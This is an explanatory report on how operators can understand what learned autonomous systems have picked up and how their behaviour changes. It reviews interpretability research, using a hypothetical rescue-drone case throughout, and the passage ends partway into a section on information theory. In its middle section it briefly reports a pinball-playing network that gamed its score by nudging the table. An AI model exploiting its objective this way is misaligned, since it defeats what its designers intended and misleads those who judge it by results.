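# Explaining to human operators what autonomous systems have learned and how their behaviour changes

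## What operators need to understand about a learning system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Usually someone still monitors it, such as a pilot on the ground who follows a group of drones or a captain on shore who follows a crewless ship. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes a general shift in which drivers, pilots and firefighters spend less time doing a single task and more time monitoring tasks that machines do. Two fields address how to keep these people informed. Human factors research studies how people work with machines, and explainable AI, a branch of computer science, looks for ways to explain how learned models work in terms people can follow.

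When engineers program a controller, they write the rules it will follow. Instructors can teach those rules from a manual, and the training stays valid until a new version comes out. Even so, *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), from the U.S. Air Force's Office of the Chief Scientist, cites earlier research in which highly trained pilots did not fully understand all the modes of their automated navigation and guidance systems. With machine learning, engineers supply data and a training procedure, and the behaviour comes from numerical weights that nobody wrote by hand. Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, explains that this leaves no "rules" to give operators, although researchers can sometimes extract some afterwards. Operators also "can't just train once and be done", because the way the system works may change every day, week or month. Some of these systems control cars, aircraft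 or power grids in real time, which leaves a person little time to assess anything.

### Six drones and a ferry lane

In a hypothetical case, an operator at a coastal rescue station supervises six drones that search for people in the water. Software chooses where the drones fly, and engineers retrain it every night on the records of past searches. For weeks the drones have begun each search at the missing person's last known position and worked outwards, much as a human crew might. One morning, after an alarm, they fly to a nearby ferry lane and search along it instead. Nobody told them to do this, and no engineer wrote a rule about ferries.

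The new behaviour could be an improvement if currents carry people towards the lane and the records of past searches contain enough cases for the system to learn this. It could also be a mistake. Ferry crews and passengers look at the water all day and report what they see, so the records may contain many finds along the lane only because more people were looking there. In both cases, the operator in the control room sees the same six symbols in an unexpected place on the map.

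In this report, the **operator** is the person who supervises an autonomous system while it works and can intervene. The operator need not have helped build or train the system. This role matches supervisory control, a notion that the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes from work of the 1970s. In supervisory control, the human decides on overall goals, monitors whether operations are normal, diagnoses difficulties and steps in when something goes wrong. A committee of the US National Academies wrote the study for a research wing of the Air Force, so its cases are mostly military.

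A **policy** is the rule, usually a learned one, by which a system chooses an action in each situation. It is written π(*s*) = *a*, where *s* is the situation and *a* is the action. For the drones, *s* might include the last known position, the wind, the current and the charge in each battery, and *a* is the next place to fly to. A **behaviour change** is a difference in what the system does in the *same* situation, caused by retraining, continued learning or self-adjustment, so that π_new(*s*) ≠ π_old(*s*). Drones that fly somewhere else because the wind has turned are following an unchanged policy in a new situation. An operator who finds them over the ferry lane cannot tell at a glance whether the policy or the situation has changed.

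An **unforeseen pattern** is a regularity that a system learned from data and acts on, but that no designer specified or expected. The link between ferry lanes and missing people is an example, whether or not it reflects anything real about the sea. Learning systems are attractive mainly because, as the U.S. Air Force scientists point out, designers do not have to anticipate every combination of conditions and prescribe a response to each, which has proved very hard. The same freedom allows unforeseen patterns, and it means that nobody has a complete list of what the system will do. The scientists also wrote that developers often do not fully understand how a learning system will behave, and that the known techniques for deriving rules from it may give an incomplete picture, so asking the engineers may not resolve an operator's questions about the ferry lanes.

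### What the operator carries in the head

An operator's **mental model** is their picture of how the system works, which they use to predict its behaviour. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (Andrews, Lilly and colleagues, 2023) describes mental models more broadly, as knowledge structures people use to describe, explain and predict the world. The rescue operator's model includes beliefs such as "they start at the last known position and work outwards", which the operator may have learned entirely from weeks of watching.

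**Situation awareness** is knowledge of what is going on at the moment. The standard definition, which Endsley gave in 1988 and which the National Academies committee adopted, has three levels:

- Level 1, perception: noticing the relevant elements of the situation. The operator sees where each drone is and how much charge it has left.
- Level 2, comprehension: understanding what those elements mean. The drones are searching the ferry lane, so nobody is searching the water around the last known position.
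- Level 3, projection: anticipating what comes next. If the drones finish the lane first, they will reach the last known position late and with little charge.

Researchers often measure situation awareness by pausing a task and asking the operator what is happening and what will happen soon. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, across a variety of domains, where situation awareness predicted performance. That number alone doesn't show how many studies looked for the link and failed to find it.

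Situation awareness needs constant updating, while the mental model behind it is more general and changes more slowly. Comprehension and projection depend on the mental model, so an outdated one causes errors that are hard to notice. Suppose the operator sees the drones above the ferry lane and assumes they are crossing it on the way to the last known position. The operator's perception is accurate, but comprehension and projection are both wrong because they are based on a model of last week's policy.

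People who supervise automation are poorly placed to catch such an error. The U.S. Air Force study describes them as "out of the loop", meaning they are slow to detect a problem and then slow to work out what it is. This is partly because the interface gives poor feedback and partly because they are watching the task instead of doing it, and vigilance can decline after as little as half an hour of monitoring. These problems arise even without machine learning, and a policy that changes overnight makes supervision harder still.

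### Seeing what it does and learning why

Human factors researchers use "transparency" to mean whatever makes a system understandable and predictable to the person overseeing it. The National Academies committee divided transparency into two parts.

**Display transparency** is real-time information on what the system is doing, what it plans to do next and what it predicts will happen. It may also cover how certain the system's assessments are, what data they use and whether the system can handle the conditions ahead. On the rescue operator's screen, this could read "searching ferry lane, last known position next, arrival in 25 minutes". Researchers have sorted this information into levels of agent transparency, which correspond to the levels of situation awareness.

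**Explanation** is information about the reasons behind an action or recommendation, usually given after the decision is made. For the drones, it might be a note that the lane ranked first because many earlier finds lay close to it. Endsley made a similar distinction between explanation, which concentrates on why and is often separate from the system's outputs, and transparency, which belongs in the operator's interface and serves a much wider range of needs.

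Display transparency directly supports the operator's situation awareness during the mission, while explanation improves the operator's mental model, which then improves situation awareness on later occasions. When time is short, the committee thought, decisions will rest mainly on the real-time display, because an operator under heavy load cannot take in a long explanation. When there is time to read and think, both can inform the decision at hand. This was the committee's opinion, and researchers disagree about how much an overloaded operator can absorb even from a display.

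The division creates a problem for the rescue operator, who would benefit most from the note about earlier finds before the drones commit to the lane but has the least time to read it then. If the note arrives at the debriefing, it improves the operator's mental model of a policy that the engineers will replace that night.

### When last month's lesson no longer holds

If a system were stable, operators could build a good mental model of it from successive explanations and would then rely less on the display. The National Academies committee wrote that training people to maintain accurate mental models will become increasingly difficult because systems that learn change their functioning over time. It concluded that operators will need more display transparency and more explanation to make up for gaps in their mental models, which it regarded as inevitable.

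*Autonomous Horizons*, the 2015 U.S. Air Force study that the committee cited on training, warns that the logic of learning systems can be opaque to the airmen who work with them. It also asks whether systems that kept learning in service would pass their lessons on to one another, or whether supposedly identical machines would come to behave differently, so that airmen could no longer predict them. Freezing the algorithms after the system is trained would avoid this, but might leave it unable to adapt to a changing world. The study recommends extensive joint training of airmen and machines, including practice outside the system's design limits, so that people learn the signs that a system is nearing those limits. It does not state that training alone cannot keep a mental model current, but this is a reasonable inference from its argument, and Endsley, who signed the study as chief scientist,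 came close to stating it in her slides four years later.

The rescue station shows how hard it is for operator training to keep up with a system that is retrained every night. An operator who works two hundred shifts a year works with a newly trained policy on every one of them. Most of the nightly updates probably change little that matters, but the operator does not know which ones do. In its chapter on training, the National Academies committee noted that instructors will have to reassess their courses constantly because the machine keeps updating its skills, and it listed this among the gaps in research.

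It made the larger gap a separate research objective, "Explainability of Learned Information and Change". The part on learned information concerns deep learning, the training of large neural networks, whose workings may never allow a full causal explanation. The committee suggested that the real decision may sometimes be whether to use such a system at all. It also noted that computer scientists do much of the work on explainable AI, and it wanted human factors researchers to contribute what they know about the limits of human comprehension. On change, the committee noted that suppliers can update even conventional automation remotely, with little notice to the operator. It had no tested method for explaining such changes, and asked for research into ways of quickly conveying how and when a system's behaviour and reasoning have changed, "perhaps using prior understanding as a benchmark".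 That last clause is important because it would make the operator's existing mental model the starting point. A message to the rescue operator would begin with "you expect a start at the last known position" and then describe how the system's behaviour now differs.

In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine cases in which expert users cannot explain why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old one on the same input. They argue that users learn over time when to rely on a system, and that an update can leave them with knowledge that applies only to the old version. Reporting every change would overwhelm users with trivial notices, while reporting none would leave them relying on habits that may no longer be justified. Halting updates would make the system less suited to its surroundings as they change. The remaining option is to choose which changes to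 report, when, and to whom. Their argument is philosophical, with a medical illustration, and is not based on observations of operators.

A system's behaviour can change without anyone releasing an update. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and asked which of the assumptions behind them still hold for AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals over many steps, use tools and keep a memory. They write that an agent that stores what it has encountered is not the same test object from one week to the next, even if no one has declared a change. They conclude that opacity, adaptation and delegation erode the operator's mental model, and that having an operator present does not by itself amount to human oversight. They left open how to test whether a person can supervise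 such a system, partly because that requires experiments with human subjects, which were outside the practices they reviewed.

### Four questions in the control room

What the rescue operator needs to know comes down to four questions:

1. What is it doing?
2. Why is it doing that?
3. What has changed?
4. Should I step in?

Designers and researchers have drawn up similar lists. Endsley asked what information the system has about the situation, what it is doing and why, what it will do next, and whether it can handle the conditions ahead. In the U.S. Air Force list, the overseer judges how much to trust the system, whether it is working properly and getting good data, whether it is still in a situation it can handle, and whether its actions will meet the goals of the operation. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) presents a display meant to show remote operators of autonomous vessels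 what the system has detected, what the autonomy is doing, and when and where a manual takeover is appropriate.

None of these lists has a separate entry for change, even though Endsley named frequent change as a difficulty in the same slides. The omission is understandable because the lists grew out of work on automation with fixed rules, but the other entries do not make up for it. An operator could see from an accurate display that the drones are over the ferry lane, and learn from a true explanation why the lane ranked first, yet still not know that the same alarm a day earlier would have sent the drones to the last known position. Without knowing this, the operator has no particular reason to doubt a plan that the system presents with its usual confidence.

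Whether to step in depends on all the other answers and on some practical conditions. The National Academies committee reports a NATO working group's conclusion that meaningful human control requires freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to do so, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. Nightly retraining puts the last two at risk. The rescue operator may have the authority and a working override, and in some fields the law requires human oversight of this kind, but the choice is still hard. Calling all six drones back could take them away from the best place to look, but the person could be missed if they stay. The operator might send two to the last known position and let four carry on, which is a sensible hedge for someone who does not know why the policy changed, though it takes a third of the search away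 from the lane.

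## How patterns nobody designed are found and put into human terms

The rescue operator had reason to split the drones because nobody could say what the new policy had learned about the ferry lane, or whether it was true. To find out, engineers and researchers work between missions to find the pattern in the policy's numerical weights and then describe it in words or examples that the operator can use.

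### Accidents, exploits and discoveries

To train a model, engineers choose a score and let a procedure adjust the weights until the score on their data is as good as they can get it. For a model *f* that predicts an outcome *y* from an input *x*, the procedure looks for weights θ that make the average error over *n* examples small:

minimise (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*_θ(*x*_i), *y*_i)

Here *L* measures how wrong a single prediction is. For a system that acts, such as the drones, the procedure searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Neither formula includes reasons, so the procedure can use any regularity that improves the score. A large body of data contains many regularities that nobody has looked for.

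A model can learn three kinds of patterns that nobody designed. An **accident of the data** is a regularity that holds in the training data but not in the system's actual work. An **exploit of the objective** is a way to score well that the scoring rule allows but that the designers would reject if they saw it. A **real discovery** is a regularity that holds beyond the training data and helps with the task.

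Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found all three when they examined what image classifiers and game-playing networks respond to. The accident involved a public collection of 9,963 photographs used to compare classifiers. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, a small copyright mark near the edge, and one classifier had learned to recognise horses by the tag. The exploit was in a pinball video game. Without using the flippers, a neural network steered the ball close to a high-scoring switch and then nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would soon have detected the nudging and ended the game. The discovery was in Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Late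 in training, the network playing it had learned to dig tunnels at the corners, an efficient strategy that human players also use.

Other discoveries are new to people too. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) mentions an algorithm that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays better than clinicians could. The X-rays evidently show defects that medicine does not yet understand, but the algorithm's developers could not isolate them.

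The drones' pattern of searching the ferry lane could be an accident, a discovery or an exploit. It would be an accident if people were found there only because ferry passengers were watching the water, and a discovery if currents carry people there. It could be an exploit if the engineers reward the policy for every person it spots in the water, because the policy could then score well by flying wherever people swim near the ferry terminal, even if none of them are missing.

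### What a good score leaves out

Engineers normally test a model on examples kept out of training, which shows whether it has only memorised its training examples. But the test examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so they contain the same accidental patterns. The classifier that relied on tags and a modern neural network that responded to the horse and its rider both recognised horses about as accurately as the best systems of the time. The pinball network scored above human level. Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that standard performance measures can miss such differences in what models rely on.

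The term "Clever Hans effect", for a model's reliance on spurious correlations, comes from animal psychology. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) retells the story of Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language. He had in fact learned to read his questioners' faces, and his answers looked like understanding until someone hid the face and he could no longer answer.

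An operator who judges the pattern by results is no better placed than Hans's audience. Suppose the drones search the ferry lane first for a month and find more people than before. A real discovery would produce that result. But if passengers keep calling in what they see, the station will keep receiving alarms from the lane, and the drones will keep finding people there even if the pattern is only an accident of who reports. The tally leaves out anyone who drifted elsewhere and was never found.

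### A model that people can read

One way round the problem is to build a model whose learned patterns people can inspect from the start. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case. In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than chance.) The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

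The reason came from another method in the comparison, which produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in his slides that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. If doctors had sent asthmatics home on the advice of a model that had learned this pattern, those patients would have missed the treatment that lowered their risk. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the error, since those asthmatics had received intensive care as well.

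The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They could have repaired that one fault, for example by retraining without the asthma variable, but they held back because they had no way to know what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive care, and a network had learned to predict lower risk for them.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables for each, and fitted a type of model that people can read term by term:

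*g*(E[*y*]) = β₀ + Σ *f*_j(*x*_j) + Σ *f*_ij(*x*_i, *x*_j)

Each *f*_j is a curve that shows how one variable, such as age, raises or lowers the predicted risk. Each *f*_ij does the same for a pair of variables and is drawn as a coloured map. The fitting procedure builds the single-variable curves first, then ranks all pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain and keeps the most useful. Here it kept 10 of 1,035 pairs, so the whole model consisted of 56 graphs. To get a prediction, one reads a value off each graph, adds these values to the baseline β₀ and converts the total into a probability. A patient with an average total has a risk of about 10%, and adding one point to that total raises the risk to about 23%. A person who reads these graphs sees the model itself, whereas a surrogate model only approximates a complex model from outside.

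The readable model reached an AUC of 0.857, slightly above the 0.849 of the best unreadable method that Caruana and colleagues ran on the same data. Its asthma graph showed the old pattern. Two other graphs suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the risk of death, and the researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed these patterns in the 1990s. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the speaker says he believes the old neural network had learned such patterns too, but they went unnoticed because the rule-based system happened to produce no rules about them. Some graphs revealed quirks in the records. The heart rate curve had an odd shape because the hospitals entered zero for the 91%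 of patients whose pulse was normal or unmeasured.

An expert can correct such a model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Each graph averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not shift the overall level of the predictions.

The method has limits that matter for autonomous systems. A second study, on hospital readmissions, had 3,956 variables and produced more than 4,000 graphs. Nobody can read that many, so Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients and the six terms that contributed most to each one's risk. Training took two to three days on a small cluster, too long for a nightly schedule on that equipment. The graphs also show only associations, so experts have to supply the causes. Finally, people can interpret a graph only if its variable means something on its own, as a patient's age does, which rules out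 variables such as the brightness of one pixel in a drone's camera image.

### Sorting thousands of explanations into a few strategies

For images, Lapuschkin and colleagues started from explanations of single decisions. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, takes the classifier's output for one picture, say its score for "horse", and divides it among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score. It works backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

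*R*_i = Σ_j (*z*_ij / Σ_i *z*_ij) *R*_j

where *R* is a neuron's share and *z*_ij is what neuron *i* contributed to neuron *j*. A neuron with a share of 6 whose two inputs contributed 1 and 2 passes back 2 and 4. The result is a heatmap of the picture that marks the pixels the score came from.

A heatmap explains one decision, and an expert who examines thousands of them will tire long before finding a pattern that some of them share. So the researchers added a second procedure, spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks the heatmaps for all pictures of a class to a common size and groups them by similarity. A calculation then indicates how many groups are clearly distinct. A person looks at a few examples from each group and works out what they have in common.

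For the classifier that relied on tags, this revealed four strategies for recognising a horse: responding to a horse with its rider, to a source tag in upright pictures, to a source tag in wide pictures, and to wooden hurdles and other surroundings of equestrian sport. To test this interpretation, the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures. The classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply, while the modern network's score hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from car to horse.

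The modern network was also flawed, because it treated plain blue padding at the edges of a picture as a sign of an aeroplane. The network needed square pictures, so the engineers had padded the others, and the padding on photographs of aeroplanes came out blue. Experts who had checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand missed the flaw, but the grouping revealed it. This is good evidence for the procedure, because the researchers did not know about the flaw in advance.

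Still, a group has to be fairly large and fairly distinct to stand out, so a pattern that affects only a handful of rare cases may never form one. A person also has to work out what each group represents, which is easy when the relevant pixels form a tag in a corner and much harder when they are spread over the whole picture. Ludwig and Mullainathan built an algorithm that estimated people's age from photographs of their faces, then used a similar technique to mark the pixels that mattered. It marked nearly everything, since almost every part of a face changes with age. Even a neat heatmap shows only which part of a picture matters, not what about it matters. If a heatmap shows that a cat detector responds to whiskers, the viewer still can't tell whether longer or shorter ones would make the animal look more like a dog.

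### Changing a face until people can name the difference

Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted explanations of what a pattern is as well as where it appears, and they wanted other people to put the pattern into words. They studied how judges in the United States decide, soon after an arrest, whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or offend again. Using records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, they trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone.

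The network's predictions were imperfect, with an AUC of 0.625, but the face alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions. Actual detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail and the quarter with the lowest, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent offences. Gender, age, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had studied explained only about 22% of the variation in the network's predictions. Paid volunteers who guessed which of two defendants a judge would jail were right only 51.4% of the time.

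So the network had picked up something that people had not. To find out what, the researchers went through these steps:

1. They took a face and used a second network, one that generates realistic faces, to alter it gradually in the direction that most raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail. This gave pairs of artificial faces that were as alike as possible except in whatever drove the prediction.
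2. They showed the pairs to volunteers, who guessed which face the network rated as more likely to go to jail and learned after each guess whether they were right. Accuracy climbed to nearly 70%.
3. They asked the volunteers to say in words what the difference was. Many gave the same answer, that one face looked better groomed. Bocconi University's account of the work puts the share at over 30%.
4. They had a separate set of people rate real mug shots for grooming and confirmed that the ratings went with the network's predictions.
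5. They produced new pairs that did not differ in grooming and repeated the exercise. This time volunteers named a wide or heavy face.

Both traits predicted the judges' actual decisions, even after the researchers controlled for demographics and the traits known from psychology. Defendants in the best-groomed quarter were jailed 5.5 percentage points less often than those in the worst-groomed quarter, and the gap for heavy faces was 7 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known of either pattern.

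The learned system here was a model of human judges, and the researchers used it to study the judges. But they intended the procedure for all behaviours that can be predicted from rich data, which include a drone's choice of route. Engineers at the rescue station could generate pairs of nearly identical search situations, with the policy more likely to choose the ferry lane in one than in the other, and ask experienced operators what differs. They would need a generator that produces realistic seas and alarms as reliably as existing generators produce faces, and it is not obvious that they could build one.

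Whatever generator is used, volunteers can only name what they already have a concept for. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure cannot produce an idea as new as gravity or probability once was. If a system has discovered something people have no word for, the volunteers will either say nothing or use the nearest word they have.

### Concepts from a superhuman chess program

Examples may convey a pattern that people have no words for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and rates positions, with a search that explores how the game might continue. The researchers defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be passed on to another player and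 helps that player solve a task.

Inside the network, each layer turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, *z*. A **concept vector** *v* is a direction in the space of such lists. Multiplying *v* and *z* entry by entry and adding up the results gives *v*·*z*, a score for how strongly the concept is present in that position. To find such vectors without any human labels, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it had considered and rated lower. They assumed that a concept explains the preference, and looked for the simplest vector that scores higher along the preferred line at every step *t*:

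minimise ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v*·*z*_t⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*_t⁻ for all *t* ≤ *T*

The plus sign marks the preferred line and the minus sign a rejected one. Minimising ‖*v*‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, pushes most of them to zero. Where a plan avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers searched only positions on which a late version of AlphaZero and a somewhat weaker one disagreed, hoping to find ideas that the program had learned late in training.

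Researchers checked the technique on concepts people already have names for. The vectors correctly separated unseen chess positions about 99% of the time for simple facts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine.

Most of the vectors found without labels were useless because they fitted a single position or repeated something known, so the researchers used two filters to remove them. The first was *teachability*. The researchers took an earlier version of the network that rarely chose AlphaZero's moves in positions typical of the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept a concept if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second was *novelty*. The researchers collected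 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and kept a concept if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 of the original candidates. The novelty filter compares games as AlphaZero's own network represents them, so it indicates what is unusual in human play but cannot show that no human has ever had the idea.

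Then came people. Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles built on three or four of the concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores without saying which player is which:

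| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Puzzles in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

All four grandmasters improved, but on small numbers of puzzles. The percentages appear to reflect 12 puzzles per phase for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one correct answers. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no grandmaster studied unrelated positions for comparison, as the artificial student had done. On one concept, a player solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. On another, a player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it in a related puzzle afterwards. The players' comments are perhaps better evidence than the scores. They called some of the ideas clever or unnatural, and explained in their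 own words what a move prevented and what it prepared.

None of these concepts has an agreed name. Schut and colleagues describe one as placing one's own pieces better while restricting the opponent's, with tactical threats on both sides of the board, and they link it to named concepts such as space. But they taught the grandmasters through a set of examples, and the grandmasters had to generalise from them. The grandmasters could do this because they had spent their lives on chess and because AlphaZero stayed the same while they studied it. A rescue operator has less training in the system's domain, and engineers may replace the policy before the lesson ends.

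### Finding and labelling features automatically

Schut and colleagues had to solve a separate optimisation problem for every concept vector. A **sparse autoencoder** looks for a whole dictionary of directions at once. It addresses a difficulty that researchers call superposition: a network seems to pack many more concepts into its neurons than it has neurons, so that a single neuron takes part in many unrelated things and makes no sense on its own. As *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) sets out, the autoencoder rewrites each internal state *x*, a list of *n* numbers, as a sum:

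*x* ≈ *x*₀ + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + … + *f*_M(*x*)*d*_M

The directions *d* are the same for every input, and there are far more of them than *n*. The number *f*_i(*x*) is zero or positive and measures how active feature *i* is. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding *x* accurately and penalises it for using many features at a time. When only a few features are active for any one input, each has a fair chance of standing for something a person would recognise. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) states that the method assumes networks store information as sums of directions and have more features than dimensions. The method could miss a pattern stored in some other form.

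A dictionary of thousands of features still needs labels, and researchers now use language models for much of that work. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for what in a text predicts an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. They trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the texts and selected the features that predicted the outcome. A language model then described each selected feature in plain words, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked". Each description is a testable hypothesis. On artificial data, where the right answers were known, the method beat the alternatives by at least 0.06 in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a method finds more of the true hypotheses and fewer false ones. The researchers also report new findings on how the parties differ in speeches to the US Congress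 and what draws readers to online headlines, both well-studied questions.

With so many features, some will match the outcome by chance. If 10,000 features are unrelated to the outcome and each has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a test anyway, about 500 will pass. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore combines large-scale hypothesis generation with formal statistical testing on the same scale.

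Other researchers apply sparse autoencoders to AI systems themselves. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats features as tags on a model's outputs and compares them across models. It found that Grok 4, a language model from xAI, stated its assumptions more often than rival models of the time. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to identify types of reasoning step in language models without anyone labelling them first, which comes close to reading a model's internal state while it works.

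Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) concede that a series of negative results has fed scepticism. They cite, among other items, a 2025 update from an interpretability team that found sparse autoencoders disappointing on practical tasks and gave the research lower priority. They argue that the failures mostly concern detecting or changing known concepts, and that the tool is strong at finding concepts nobody had thought of. Unforeseen patterns call for that second use. The same five people wrote the headline study, so they have a stake in the method. That study dealt only with text, and whether the method would find a pattern such as "prefers ferry lanes" in a drone's navigation network is an open question.

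### Whether the name fits the machine

Someone who studies a graph, a group of heatmaps or a pair of faces will nearly always find an explanation for what they see, but it may not reflect what the machine learned. Ludwig and Mullainathan call this the Rorschach test problem, after the ink blots in which people see whatever is on their minds. If they had examined the altered faces themselves, they could not have told whether a hypothesis came from the network or from their own imagination, so they left the naming to strangers and checked how many agreed. Agreement is some evidence that a name is right, but people share habits of perception and can agree on a wrong one.

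Caruana and colleagues had the same difficulty with a much simpler picture, a graph of pneumonia risk against age that has small jumps at 67 and 86. They suggested that the first jump might be due to retirement, which could change people's activity or their access to care. They found the second harder to explain, and wondered whether doctors treat patients over 85 differently or whether the model had produced the jump by chance. Retirement is a reasonable explanation for the first jump, but the graph doesn't support it over many others.

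The patterns a model learns can also be unstable. Ludwig and Mullainathan explain that when two inputs are correlated, a model fitted to one sample may rely on the first and a model fitted to another sample may rely on the second, with almost identical predictions. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). Leask, Bussmann and colleagues concluded the same year that the features are not canonical units of analysis (cited in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, 2025). If a second run produces a different set of features, a label from the first run describes one possible way to divide up the network's behaviour.

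One way to check a name is to test whether people who know it can predict the machine's output on cases that weren't used to find it. They should be able to if the name captures what the machine responds to. The separate raters who scored mug shots for grooming provided a test of this kind, and checking whether the jump at 86 reappears in a new sample of pneumonia patients would be another. Engineers could tell operators that the drones now favour ferry lanes and ask them to predict the policy's choices on a hundred archived alarms. However, a name can pass this test because it describes something that is only correlated with what the machine responds to. Well-groomed people may differ from others in some other way, and the network may be responding to that.

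Intervention is a stricter test, in which researchers change the feature, leave everything else alone and see whether the output changes. Cutting out the source tag and pasting it onto the Ferrari did this, and so did changing the padding around the aeroplanes, which strongly affected the network's answers. Schut and colleagues pushed AlphaZero's internal state towards the vector for a known strategic concept. The network then solved more puzzles on that theme, with larger gains for vectors that had done better in the earlier tests. Ludwig and Mullainathan randomly altered how well-groomed or heavy faces looked and showed them, with criminal records, to volunteers who played the judge. The volunteers were more likely to jail people whose faces looked less groomed or less heavy. This shows that the traits can sway human decisions, though the researchers do not claim to have proved that the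 traits swayed the judges of Mecklenburg County.

A pattern can pass both checks and still be a bad guide. Asthma lowered the predicted risk of death in new patients as well as earlier ones, and anyone who switched the asthma variable on would have seen the prediction fall. People recognised the danger because they knew things about hospitals that were not in the model. At the rescue station, engineers could replay old alarms with the ferry lane erased from the chart. If the drones no longer flew there, the engineers would know that the policy relies on the lane. To learn whether missing people are more likely to be there, they would need evidence that does not depend on ferry passengers, such as the tracks of drifting buoys released at sea.

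## Condensing the system's current state for the operator

Engineers need days to replay old alarms or track drifting buoys, but an operator who sees six drones turn towards the ferry lane may have only a minute. The operator then depends on a **state summary**, a condensed account of the system's present condition that can be taken in during work. A good summary keeps every difference that would change what the operator does next and can drop the rest. For example, a rescue operator doesn't need to know whether an outbound drone has 80% or 75% of its charge, but does need to know whether a drone with 30% left is five or forty minutes from base.

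Designers can apply that rule only if they know in advance which differences will matter, which is hard with a learned policy. Before the morning of the ferry lane, a designer could reasonably have left each search's starting point off the screen, because the drones had always started at the last known position.

### Six drones and twelve bits

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, can measure how much a summary leaves out. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose each of the six drones is searching, travelling, returning or in trouble, all four states are equally likely, and each drone's state is independent of the others. Identifying one drone's state then takes two yes-or-no questions, or log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and identifying the states of all six takes 6 × 2 = 12 bits.

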